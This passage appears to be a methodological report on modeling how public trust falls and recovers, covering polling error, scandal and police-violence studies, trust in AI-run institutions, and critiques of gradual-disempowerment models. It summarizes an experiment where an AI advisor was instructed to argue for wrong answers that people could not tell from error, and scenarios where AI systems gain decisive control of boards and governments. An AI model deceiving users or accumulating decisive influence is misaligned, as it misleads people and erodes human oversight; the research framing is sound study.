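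A change in trust can exceed the margin of error and still not be a response to performance. Pew Research Center's *Striking findings from 2025* reports that Americans' trust in the federal government fell to 17% from 22% the year before. With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error for the change would be about 3.5 points, so the drop is probably real. But the presidency changed parties between the polls, so part of the drop may be the usual partisan swing.

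### Testing the method on invented data

Before applying a method to real polls, a modeler should check that it works on data for which the answer is known. This is a recovery test (the word refers to recovering the correct rates, not to trust recovering):

1. Pick the true rates, such as time constants of 2 years for falls and 6 for rises.
2. Use them to simulate trust over the same number of years as the real record, with the real performance series as input.
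3. Draw a simulated poll of 1,000 people from each year.
4. Estimate the rates from these polls, exactly as with real data.
5. Repeat this a thousand times and compare the estimates with the true rates.
6. Do it all again with equal true rates. A test at the 95 percent level should report an asymmetry in only about 5 percent of these runs.

The error-correction regression fails this test if the modeler ignores sampling error. When a poll comes out too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and this looks just like trust closing a gap. Take a symmetric model with a time constant of 6 years, so that k is 0.154. Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives a variance of 9, and the polls have an error variance of 2.1. However many years of data there are, the estimate will settle near:

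(0.154 × 9 + 2.1) / (9 + 2.1) = 0.31

That corresponds to a time constant of 2.7 years, less than half the true value. Under the same conditions, a time constant of 2 years would be estimated as 1.4, so noise also makes any real difference between the rates look smaller.

The remedy is to estimate the underlying trust and the polling error together. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) did this for long-term trends in 3,377 pooled surveys. But the output of such a model is smoothed, like Bell's trend line, so a modeler shouldn't treat it as data in a second model.

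A recovery test can also show whether the record is long enough to distinguish a slow recovery from an incomplete one. Suppose trust starts at 0.40 and moves toward 0.60 with a time constant of 6 years. In a rival model, remembered violations lower the target to 0.52, and the time constant is 3 years. The two paths stay within 2 points of each other for the first five years. After ten years they are 4.6 points apart, barely more than the margin of error for comparing two polls.

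Passing the test shows only that the method works if the equations are right, because the simulated data came from those equations. A harder test uses data simulated from a different model, such as the contact equation, which has avoidance but no negativity bias. If the method still reports a negativity bias, then a negativity bias it reports in real data can't be trusted either.

### Predicting years left out of the fitting

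A model can fit past data by matching chance variation, so the modeler should set aside the final years of the record, estimate the rates from the earlier years, and then predict the final ones. If the years set aside were scattered at random instead, the model could get close just by interpolating between the years on either side.

The block also needs to contain at least one fall and one recovery. A model can predict ten years of decline perfectly with any recovery rate, because that rate has no effect on its predictions while trust is falling.

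A modeler should compare both the symmetric and asymmetric versions with the simplest forecast, which is that trust next year will equal trust this year. That forecast is hard to improve on when the stock changes slowly. If true trust typically changes by 3 points a year and each poll samples 1,000 people, the forecast of no change will typically miss by 3.6 points. A model that predicted every true change perfectly, but started from last year's poll, would still miss by about 2. Because even a perfect model would only reduce the typical miss from 3.6 points to about 2, a modeler may need many years of predictions to tell two decent models apart.

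Giving a model the actual performance figures for the years set aside tests how well it represents the public's response. A real forecast would also have to predict performance, which is usually harder.

### National records of trust and the economy

The political scientist John Sides, writing for Good Authority, compared Americans' trust in government with the change in disposable income per person in presidential election years from 1964 to 2008. As quoted by Mother Jones, he found that the change in income explained about 75 percent of the variance in trust, or 73 percent with 1964 excluded.

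The comparison includes only 12 elections, however. Even if they were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 34 to 93 percent. The relationship is also symmetric, and nobody can estimate separate rates for gains and losses from 12 points spaced four years apart. Data from later years suggest that the relationship leaves something out. In 2019, unemployment was near a 50-year low, yet trust was at 17 percent in Bell's compilation.

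Hetherington and Rudolph offer an explanation based on priming, in which people judge a government by whatever is currently on their minds (*Priming, Performance, and the Dynamics of Political Trust*, 2008). In their interview with Sides, they say that public attention moved during George W. Bush's second term from terrorism, where people saw the government as successful, to an economy in trouble. Trust then dropped in both parties. Their later book, *Why Washington Won't Work*, concludes that trust is unlikely to rise much unless foreign concerns dominate and the economy is consistently strong.

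Attention could produce an impact asymmetry even if people give good and bad economic news the same weight. If half the public is thinking about the economy in a recession but only a tenth in a boom, a downturn will have five times the effect of an equally large upturn. A modeler can test this by adding a series for attention, such as the share of people who name the economy as the country's most important problem. If separate weights for good and bad years then no longer improve the predictions, attention probably caused the asymmetry.

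Hetherington and Rudolph also gave people information about things the government had done well. Trust rose slightly among Democrats and not at all among Republicans. This suggests that good news has little effect on trust in "the government", but without a matching test of bad news, the result doesn't show that bad news has a larger effect.

Keele (2007), in *Social Capital and the Dynamics of Trust in Government*, examined why Americans' trust in government never returned to the levels of the 1950s and 1960s, even when government performance improved. A model with performance as its only input could fit this pattern only with a very slow recovery or a permanent effect of past failures. Keele tested performance together with social capital, meaning people's involvement in their communities and trust in each other. Both affected trust in government, but social capital appeared to account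 for the decline over 40 years.

If Keele is right, we can learn little from the slow recovery about how people forgive governments. But two series that both decline for decades can easily match closely, even when neither affects the other. Losing trust in government may also make people withdraw from community life. Sides and Keele each found a strong relationship over many of the same years using different inputs, so we can't tell from a good fit which input belongs in the model.

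Wolak and Palus (2010), in *The Dynamics of Public Confidence in U.S. State and Local Government*, applied error-correction models to yearly measures from 1968 to 2004. They found that confidence in state and local government follows the national economy and whether the public wants more or less government, but also responds to factors specific to states and localities. They set out to explain why confidence changes, not to compare how fast it rises and falls. With 37 years of data and several explanations to test, they would have had little information left to estimate separate rates for gains and losses.

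### Scandals and police violence

A sudden event makes the timing much clearer than gradual economic change does. The best evidence on recovery comes from corruption scandals in Spanish local government. In *Trust no more?*, Solé Ollé and Sorribas combined records of scandals between 1999 and 2009 with a 2009 survey, so some scandals were recent by then and others up to ten years old. Perceptions of corruption gradually returned to their pre-scandal levels, but the loss of trust in local politicians lasted longer.

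The researchers attribute the lasting effect to other consequences of corruption, including strained budgets and fragmented local governments, rather than to path dependence, in which people forget the details but don't forgive the politicians. Trust stayed low at least partly because government performance did, so a model that added a long memory of the scandal would count the same damage twice. However, a single survey compares different towns instead of following each town through its recovery, and towns with early scandals may differ from those with later ones.

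Ben-Menachem and Torrats-Espinosa (2024), in *Police violence reduces trust in the police among Black residents*, used a health survey under way in Chicago in August 2020, when police in Kenosha, Wisconsin, shot Jacob Blake, a Black man. Before the shooting, 49 percent of Black respondents trusted the police. The share was 13 to 16 percentage points lower in each of the next two weeks. White respondents' trust didn't change noticeably.

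This is good evidence of a rapid fall, though an armed teenager's shooting of three people at the Kenosha protests two days later may have contributed to it. The evidence about recovery is much weaker, because only 154 Black respondents answered in the four weeks after Blake's shooting, or fewer than 40 a week. The margin of error on each week's figure is therefore roughly 16 points, about as large as the effect. The researchers describe the effect among Black adults under 45 as lasting three weeks, but a sample this small can't show whether trust had recovered by the fourth.

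The smallest groups produce impossible results. Among Black respondents with a previous arrest or jail term, trust started at 36 percent and fell by an estimated 42 points in the second week, which would leave it below zero. There were only 26 such respondents in all four weeks.

An existing trend can also be mistaken for the effect of an event. Nägel and Nivette (2023), in *The Rodney King incident and verdict revisited*, reexamined confidence in the police after Los Angeles officers beat King, a Black motorist, in 1991. They found robust evidence that the beating lowered confidence. The evidence that the officers' acquittal in April 1992 also lowered it was much weaker, because confidence was already falling.

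Different groups may also recover at different speeds. *Racial Differences in Attitudes Toward the Police* (Tuch and Weitzer, 1997) used national and Los Angeles polls from the late 1970s to 1996 and found that well-known cases of police brutality affected Black and Hispanic people's attitudes for longer than white people's. *Incidents of Police Misconduct and Public Opinion* (Weitzer, 2002) found that unfavorable ratings of the police in Los Angeles and New York rose after almost every major incident, especially among African Americans, and concluded that the damage might last a long time.

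Averaging groups that recover at different speeds can make a complete recovery look incomplete. Suppose half the public recovers with a time constant of 1 year and the other half with one of 10 years. Average trust closes 52 percent of the gap in two years, but only 82 percent in ten. A model with a single time constant, fitted to the first two years, would predict 98 percent after ten. The modeler might attribute the shortfall to permanent damage, although the slower half is still recovering.

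### Studies that follow the same people

*Asymmetry in process-based model relationships* (2021) used repeated surveys of adolescents who had been through the courts. The analysis compared each adolescent's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant. It also separated accumulated improvements from accumulated declines in how fairly the adolescents thought the police behaved.

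When the adolescents rated the fairness of the police in general, improvements and declines had equally strong associations with changes in legitimacy, their sense that the police deserve their authority. The associations were unequal when they rated particular encounters. An asymmetry in reactions to single events may therefore not carry over to broader judgments, so a modeler whose input is a yearly rating of overall conduct has reason to start with equal weights for improvements and declines. The main objection is that the adolescents rated both fairness and legitimacy, so a change in mood could have moved both ratings.

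Oliveira, whose Australian survey found different asymmetries for different attitudes to the police, also tested whether people's earlier views changed the effect of an encounter. Earlier views changed the effect on trust in police effectiveness, but there was little sign that they changed the effect on trust in fairness or the duty to obey. A regression for effectiveness may therefore need rates that depend on the current level of trust. With only two interviews, the study can't show how quickly the effect of an encounter fades.

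In *The Dynamics of Trust and Trustworthiness Perceptions in a Government Agency*, Van Fossen, Bakare and colleagues (2025) surveyed 97 Florida residents about the National Hurricane Center every week for 25 weeks of a hurricane season. Residents' trust changed from week to week even though nothing unusual had happened between them and the agency. Their views of its ability, benevolence and integrity in one week predicted their trust in the next, and trust also predicted those views, which supports a reinforcing loop between the two.

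Several of these relationships weakened substantially when the researchers used a gap of two weeks instead of one. If trust were purely a slow stock, one extra week should hardly matter, so much of the weekly change is probably a short-lived reaction on top of any slower movement. The study provides little evidence about recovery over years, because a stock with a time constant of 6 years closes only about 8 percent of a gap in 25 weeks. The published findings also cover how one week's answers predict the next week's, but not whether trust falls faster than it rises.

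*Stable or variable distrust?* (2026) uses better data for that purpose, from 15 waves of a Dutch survey between 2008 and 2023. The study separates people's level of trust from its long-term variability and short-term variation to explain how they vote. Researchers could use the same data to estimate separate rates for rises and falls in trust if they matched it with a good measure of government performance.

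Following individuals would also help rule out a generational explanation. *The recession generation?* (Valgarðsson, 2024) separated the effects of age, period and generation on trust in six countries hit hard by the 2008 financial crisis. The results are tentative, but if a crisis lastingly lowers trust among people who come of age during it, national trust may recover only as new generations replace them. A model fitted to the national average would then have a time constant of decades, even if most individuals recovered within a year or never lost trust.

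None of these studies set out to estimate separate time constants for falling and rising trust in an institution. A modeler who needs both will have to estimate or assume them.

### A checklist for someone else's model

1. Which asymmetry does the paper claim, and do its equations contain that one? A ratio of reactions to good and bad news can't justify a ratio of time constants.
2. Does the model have a measured input for performance? Without one, lopsided shocks could explain any difference between rises and falls.
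3. Could the result have come out differently? The median ratio of 3 in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* couldn't, given the parameter values its modelers chose.
4. How much worse does a symmetric model do on the same data? If the paper doesn't report one, its good fit is no evidence of asymmetry.
5. Did the modelers predict years that they hadn't used to set the parameters, including a fall and a recovery? Their predictions should also beat a forecast of no change.
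6. How wide are the intervals for the two rates? "Six years" means little if the data also allow two years or no recovery.
7. Did the method find the right rates in simulated data, and find no asymmetry when there was none?
8. Did the modelers test other explanations for slow recovery, such as avoidance, changes in attention, generational replacement and performance that stayed poor?
9. Do the conclusions hold across the whole range of plausible rates?

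## How trust in AI-run and human-run institutions differs

An AI-run institution is a body in which AI systems make most of the decisions, whoever is formally in charge. A modeler could give it the same equations as a human-run institution, but four values may need to change: the starting level of trust, the loss after a failure, the recovery, and how far one institution's failure lowers trust in others. Direct evidence is scarce, because most experiments involve people who took advice from a chatbot, worked with a robot or read about a government algorithm. Clients of an AI-run benefits office couldn't just ignore its decisions, as they could a chatbot's advice.

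### Starting levels

People can trust an AI tool, the company that makes it, or a government that lets it make decisions, and trust in one poorly predicts trust in the others. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), for example, asks Americans about a federal chatbot that answers questions about government services. Someone could trust that chatbot to explain a benefit but object to letting it decide who gets one.

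AI companies do badly in polls. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters don't trust the companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five British people aren't fans of the AI giants, though people can dislike a company and still rely on it. Trust in human-run institutions is also low. Gallup's 20% figure for large technology companies is slightly above the 17% of Americans who told Pew they trusted the federal government, although the two questions differ.

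An AI system in a federal agency would probably also inherit some of the public's feelings about whoever is in power. In a survey by AP-NORC (2026), 44% of Americans reported at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, that share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

Trust in AI tools seems to start high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each make 50 predictions about whether an AI had correctly judged which color of moving dots was most common. Participants had to base their predictions on the AI's reported confidence. The researchers estimate that people initially assumed an AI reporting 50 percent confidence would be right about 65 percent of the time.

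*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human advisors. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In one of the four experiments, the advisor was GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, or another participant. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83 percent of people with an AI advisor switched to its answer, compared with 50 percent of those with a human advisor.

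This gap probably reflects the AI's arguments more than any prior faith in AI. The researchers didn't reveal who the advisor was, and people with a human advisor were about equally likely to take it for an AI. About half of them switched, whichever they believed. The AI's messages were also four times as long. The human advisors were participants with no special knowledge, so the experiment can't show how an AI would compare with an experienced official.

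People may start out more wary of an AI that makes decisions than of one that gives advice. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes how Fabian Dvorak and other economists had more than 3,000 people play games for real money. In some games an algorithm made choices that affected another person's earnings, and trust was lower when people knew that AI was involved. An AI-run institution is more like that algorithm than like a chatbot giving advice, so experiments on advice are a poor source for its starting level of trust.

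### What a failure costs

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, review older research on "algorithm aversion", which suggests that people judge algorithms harshly for their mistakes. When people didn't know how well an algorithm or a human advisor performed, they had no preference between them. After seeing both make mistakes, they reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human, unless the algorithm could learn.

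Since trust here means willingness to rely, the studies of reliance are a better guide than research on forgiveness to how much trust a failure destroys. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a Journal of Marketing press release about a marketing study, reports that consumers are more forgiving when an algorithm fails than when a person does. This seems to contradict the studies of reliance, but forgiveness concerns blame. A driver may switch off a satellite navigation system after a wrong turn without blaming it.

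The experiment with GPT-5 allows a rough estimate of impact asymmetry. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Before the AI had any track record, 74 percent of people switched to its answer when it disagreed with them. (This is lower than 83 percent because it comes from a group in which the AI was right only half the time, which makes it a fairer baseline.) After four correct answers, 90 percent switched. After two correct and two incorrect answers, 55 percent did.

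If right and wrong answers had counted equally, two of each would have left the share at 74 percent. If each correct answer instead adds one fixed amount and each incorrect answer removes another, the four correct answers added 16 points, or 4 each, and the two incorrect answers removed 27 points, or 13.5 each. The ratio of loss to gain is then 3.4. On a log-odds scale, which allows for the limited room above 90 percent, it is about 2.5. Both ratios are above the highest average for human institutions, 2.0, but they depend on an exploratory comparison between groups of fewer than 80 people. With human advisors, the three shares were 50, 51 and 45 percent, too close together to give a useful ratio.

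The ratio could be high partly because people expect an AI to be right, as did the participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's study who had first received accurate advice. Li and Steyvers found evidence for this when they fitted separate learning rates for right and wrong answers. People learned more from an overconfident AI's mistakes, but more from an underconfident AI's successes. The ratio may depend, then, on how an institution presents itself. An AI-run tax office that promised perfect accuracy would lose more trust after an error than one that had published its error rate.

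A single mistake can also have almost no effect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at people who were at least 90 percent sure of their answer and barely changed their minds when an AI contradicted them. They responded less to the AI on the next task, but most of them had responded little to it all along. After allowing for this, they were only 0.7 percentage points less likely to change their estimate at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

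People also have to learn of a mistake before it lowers their trust. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had the AI argue against the correct answer that each participant was most confident about. Among people who had received the correct answers to earlier questions, 67 percent gave in to an AI that had always been right before, and 21 percent to one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the shares were 38 and 48 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, so the AI's four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect. The researchers tested human advisors only with feedback, so unnoticed mistakes may do just as little damage to trust in a human advisor.

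How much trust an institution loses per failure depends on who discovers its failures and publishes them. A patient learns fairly soon that a hospital lost a test result, but someone an algorithm wrongly ranks low for housing may never learn that anything went wrong.

Participants were also poor at recognizing deception. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for wrong answers, but people who had seen it fail every time rated honest error and deliberate misleading as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). In the laboratory study of promises and lies, only deception did lasting damage to trust. If the public can't tell an AI system's errors from its deceptions, a modeler can't assume that remembered violations will include all of its deceptions and none of its honest errors.

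### Recovery, and trust that levels off

Experiments with robots have measured how much trust recovers after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction tasks. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when the robot delivered materials successfully, then fell to 57.0 when it failed, a loss 1.7 times the gain. After the robot showed a sad face and apologized, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 percent of the loss. In a second task, the same kind of apology recovered 38 percent. *When Robots Say No* (2025), with 38 participants, found that trust recovered further if the robot explained itself.

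Neither experiment can provide a time constant in years, and a robot's apology differs from a government's. But both suggest that an explanation can increase the gain in trust as well as stop the loss.

A developer can replace a faulty AI model within days, so an AI-run institution's conduct could improve much faster than a police force's. Whether trust would also recover faster depends on what people think has changed. The modeler could clear the stock of remembered violations if people regard the new AI model as a new decision-maker, but should keep it if they see the same institution with a new version number. The finding that people are more tolerant of an algorithm that can learn is weak evidence for the first view.

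Trust in AI can also stop rising even when the AI has not failed. *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* uses a standard system dynamics pattern called "Limits to Success", in which growth eventually runs into a constraint. Users who think a chatbot performs well respond to it emotionally and use it more, which raises their trust. Over time, the emotional effect wears off, users become more distant from the chatbot, and biases limit further growth in trust. Trust then levels off or declines, even if the chatbot's performance never changes.

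A simple equation with this behavior, though not the paper's own, is:

change in trust per month = 0.5 × trust − 0.625 × trust²

Trust levels off at 0.80, where the two terms cancel. Performance doesn't appear in this equation, so a chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time and one that is right 95 percent of the time would reach the same level of trust. In the gap-closing equation, trust levels off at perceived performance. A survey that found steady trust of 0.80 would fit both equations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the system's accuracy and see whether trust changed. The chatbot experiments without feedback come close to this test, and in them accuracy made no clear difference to reliance.

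### How far one failure spreads

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants in total, to test whether people generalize failures of government AI more than failures of officials, an effect they call "algorithmic transference". In a typical study, people read that either an algorithm or a person in one state had miscalculated benefits. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, in a different state was to make similar errors, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

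| Failure that participants read about | Participants | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to disability care in Arkansas | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Wrong social security payments in Britain | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud accusations in Michigan | 202 with technology backgrounds | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Wrong unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
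| Mishandled consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| Errors in a police system to prevent child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 |

The researchers attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are much alike. In the unemployment study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this accounted for about 70 percent of the difference in expected failure. Knowing more about AI made no difference. When another study described the states' algorithms as very different from each other, the ratings were nearly equal, at 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person.

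Human oversight also removed the effect. When the second state's algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, expected failure dropped from 5.39 to 4.30, slightly below the 4.60 for a person working alone. Participants knew only that a person had the final say, which would also be true of an official who approved every recommendation without reading it. The promise of oversight could therefore protect trust without improving the decisions.

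The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure. Without a group that didn't, the studies can't separate the spread of distrust from a lower opinion of algorithms that people already held. This matters most for the police study, where trust in a second department averaged 2.52 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. Only 0.36 of that 1.50-point gap, about a quarter, came from participants expecting the second algorithm to fail too. Much of the rest may exist because people already trusted algorithms less, especially for a task as sensitive as protecting children.

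Distrust of one person also carries over to others. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* summarizes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, with nearly 12,000 participants. In ten studies, people played games for money and then decided whether to trust a new partner. In the others, they imagined everyday situations, such as asking a coworker to keep a secret. A good experience raised trust in the next person, and a bad one lowered it by about twice as much.

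Trust in algorithms didn't fall even when an algorithm kept all of a player's money. This is the opposite of what Longoni and colleagues would predict. Roberts explains this by arguing that people don't treat AI agents as one group, because they don't see dealing with them as social.

The two findings may concern different kinds of failure. A partner who keeps the money has exploited the player, and people may take this as evidence about other people but not about software. A benefits algorithm that gets most of its sums wrong has shown incompetence, and people may reasonably suspect that similar software has similar faults. If so, distrust would spread further among AI-run institutions after incompetence and further among human-run ones after exploitation. An experiment could test this by crossing both kinds of failure with both kinds of decision-maker.

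Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies develop their own AI systems or buy them from various contractors, so the systems probably differ. If many agencies used the same commercial model, though, a fault in one office would be evidence about the rest, and people would be right to generalize from it.

A modeler can let a fixed share of each loss of trust carry over to similar institutions. Suppose ten agencies each have one serious failure every ten years, which lowers trust in the agency responsible by 0.10. If a tenth of that loss carries over to each of the others, every agency loses an average of 0.019 a year. If half carries over, every agency loses an average of 0.055 a year, and more than four-fifths of that comes from other agencies' failures. An agency with an excellent record would then have little control over how much the public trusts it. The modeler should let some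 of each gain carry over too, because otherwise trust will fall simply because the model contains more agencies.

Many institutions will combine people and AI, which complicates who gets the blame for errors. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) predicts that if an AI visibly checks a human expert's work, people will lose less trust in the expert after an error, but will also give the AI some of the credit the expert would have received. A model with separate stocks of trust in an institution's staff and its software could represent both effects.

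### Use without trust, and trust without checking

How much people actually rely on an institution can differ from how willing they are to rely on it, because sometimes, as with the tax authority, they have no alternative. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud, and the state seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax returns. Longoni and colleagues point out that people usually can't choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their claim, but they can decide not to apply. In their studies, people who had read about a failed algorithm were less willing to apply for benefits than people who had read about a failed official.

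AP-NORC found that daily use of AI chatbots rose from 6% of Americans in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while the public remained skeptical about AI. People may be using chatbots they don't trust, or the daily users may trust chatbots and the skeptics may be other people. The chatbot experiments give clearer evidence because they measured trust and use in the same group. People who had seen an AI give four wrong answers rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% then adopted its answer to a question they were unsure about.

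Ðula, Berberena and colleagues (2024), in *From challenges to opportunities*, separate trust from use in a system dynamics model of a software developer with an AI assistant. Trust starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusts over an assumed two weeks, and changes only while the developer uses the assistant. With five new tasks a week, the developer can cope alone and never uses it. At seven, the workload leads the developer to start using the assistant, and trust then rises. By week 20, the developer uses it for about seven hours a week.

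The model's most surprising result is that making the assistant twice as fast leads to less use and slightly less trust. The researchers attribute this to the assistant clearing the backlog sooner, so the developer spends less time with it. But by their description of the equations, trust depends on how fast the developer works *without* the assistant, and that speed improves as using the assistant makes the developer less emotionally engaged. The assistant's own speed doesn't directly increase trust. A modeler who added that effect might get the opposite result.

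Trust can also lead people to check less. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 100 of them wrong, and the share of decisions that people check is 1 minus their trust. At a trust level of 0.30, they catch 70 errors. At 0.90, they catch 10, and the office could make 700 errors before they caught 70 again. High trust would then last because people miss the evidence against it, as low trust did in the avoidance model. This can also happen in a human-run office, but there the clerks may notice mistakes that clients miss.

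### Which values are known

In this table, "measured" means that researchers observed the value in at least one relevant setting, and "inferred" means that a modeler has to estimate it from a different setting.

| Parameter | Human-run institutions | AI-run institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Measured: 17% or 39% for the American government, depending on the survey | Unknown: high for chatbot advice, but lower in games where AI affects earnings |
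| Ratio of loss to gain | Measured: 1.0 to 2.0 on average for imagined events | Inferred: 1.7 for a robot, roughly 2.5 to 3.4 for a chatbot |
| Loss from failures that nobody reports | Inferred: little or none | Inferred: none detectable for a chatbot in Jones and colleagues |
| Time constant of recovery | Unknown: no separate estimates for falls and recoveries | Unknown: robots regained 38 to 44 percent of lost trust after an apology |
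| Lasting penalty for deception | Inferred: found between individuals in a laboratory | Unknown: people couldn't tell deception from error |
| Spread to similar institutions | Inferred: between individuals, distrust spreads about twice as strongly as trust | Unknown: greater than for officials in Longoni and colleagues, absent in Roberts's games |
| Use despite low trust | Measured: parents enrolled children in a school run by a municipality they distrusted | Inferred: 61 percent followed a chatbot they rated as unreliable |
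| Decline in checking as trust rises | Unknown | Unknown |

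## Putting both kinds of trust into a disempowerment model

Several researchers have modeled how people could lose control of their institutions to AI, but most of their models leave out trust. Before adding trust, a modeler needs to know what drives the loss of control in these models and whether trust could affect it.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can neglect people. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages needs citizens who are educated, productive and willing to pay.

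If AI does the work instead, both protections weaken. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much like states that live on oil revenue. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence the government, which would make the companies harder for voters to restrain. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power and everyone was just following local incentives.

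Trust is not a variable in this argument. Governments hand decisions to AI because rival states do, because it is efficient, and because it gives them more control. Firms do so because their competitors would otherwise overtake them. But trust plausibly affects at least two of the steps. States rely on citizens to pay taxes and obey laws voluntarily, which they do more readily when they trust the state. Kulveit and colleagues list freedom from corruption as one attraction of AI administrators, which would appeal most to people who distrust human officials.

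*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A public that lost trust in AI after a bad failure might at least interrupt its adoption. How long the interruption lasted would depend partly on how fast trust recovered.

### Who can decide an outcome

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure human influence by who can settle a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

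For example, on a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, which makes ten possible coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human. If they take a third, the two remaining people can't win any vote without an AI system's support, and the three AI systems can win every vote by themselves. People can therefore lose influence faster than they lose seats.

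AI can also gain influence without a board seat by shaping which options reach the board. Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also meet that condition, so a modeler has to check who is in the coalition.

None of the three metrics includes trust. The board has the same ten coalitions however much the public trusts it. But distrust of the board's human members could lead a government to replace them with AI. A modeler could then use the coalitions to measure delegation to AI, and treat trust as a cause of that delegation.

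### Where the 15-to-35-year forecast comes from

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models the loss of human capacity, meaning people's ability to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. In this account, AI-driven media direct attention to dramatic crises, officials under pressure hand more decisions to AI, and the experts who could have questioned those decisions leave or lose their skills. The capacity equation is:

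capacity next year = capacity now × (1 − 0.08 × delegation − 0.09 if capacity goes unused)

Sahoo reports that capacity falls below a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards, such as formal ways to contest an AI system's decisions.

These dates depend on where the threshold is, and Sahoo doesn't give a number for it or a formula for how delegation grows. If AI makes every decision from the start, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year, to 6 percent of its original level after 15 years and 2 percent after 20, so the threshold would have to be between 2 and 6 percent. Sahoo also describes a slower scenario, with annual losses of 3 and 2 percent, that reaches the threshold in 40 to 50 years. Under full delegation, capacity would then still be between 8 and 13 percent, so no single threshold fits both scenarios.

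The dates with safeguards are also inconsistent. The text gives 25 to 35 years, a graph gives 25 years plus or minus 4, and the sensitivity analysis gives a delay of only 5 to 10 years.

Sahoo takes the two annual losses from earlier literature, but the support is weak. The figure closest to 0.08 is a loss of 8 percent a year during the privatization of British prisons, which Sahoo credits to a 1989 book, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. For the loss from disuse, Sahoo cites several papers, including one titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, for skill losses of 5 to 20 percent a month, and writes that scaling them to a year gives 8 to 12 percent. But a loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent a year.

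A more basic problem is that nothing in the equation can raise capacity. As long as some delegation continues, capacity will eventually fall below any threshold above zero. The equation therefore guarantees a point of no return, which Sahoo presents as a robust finding because it appears in all three scenarios tested. The equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for a more ambitious set of reforms.

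Sahoo discusses trust only when describing the "legitimacy paradox", in which people may trust an AI system most when its work is too complex for them to check. This idea is plausible and important, but the equations don't include it.

### Trust and controversy

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, do include trust. They model how public trust in AI-run governance and controversies about it affect each other. Each person's trust depends on other people's trust, on their own initial trust and on controversy, which lowers it. Controversy depends on a memory of the past:

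memory next step = γ × memory + β × controversy + α × trust

controversy = background level + memory

Here γ is how much of the memory persists, β is how strongly one controversy feeds the next, and α is the effect of trust. Lai and colleagues never let α be negative, so higher trust leads to more controversy. They call this a modeling choice and suggest that trust makes failures more noticeable. People may well react more strongly when a system they trusted fails. But the choice also means that a scandal, by lowering trust, reduces future controversy and helps trust recover. If distrustful people are quicker to see wrongdoing, as the research on prior attitudes suggests, lower trust should instead lead to more controversy, which would lower trust further.

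The main result is that the system becomes unstable when β passes about 0.50, but trust has very little to do with this threshold. Without trust in the model, each step multiplies the memory of a controversy by β + γ. Since γ is 0.5 in these runs, that factor reaches 1 when β reaches 0.5. At a factor of 0.9, a controversy fades by half in about seven steps, and at 1.1 it doubles in about seven. Above 1, controversy grows by itself and lowers trust.

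Reversing the sign of α would hardly move the boundary, because the links between trust and controversy are weak. In a one-person version of the model with values from the middle of the paper's ranges, the reversal lowers β's limit from 0.504 to 0.496. The sign matters much more for what the model implies about trust, since it determines whether a loss of trust weakens or intensifies the next controversy.

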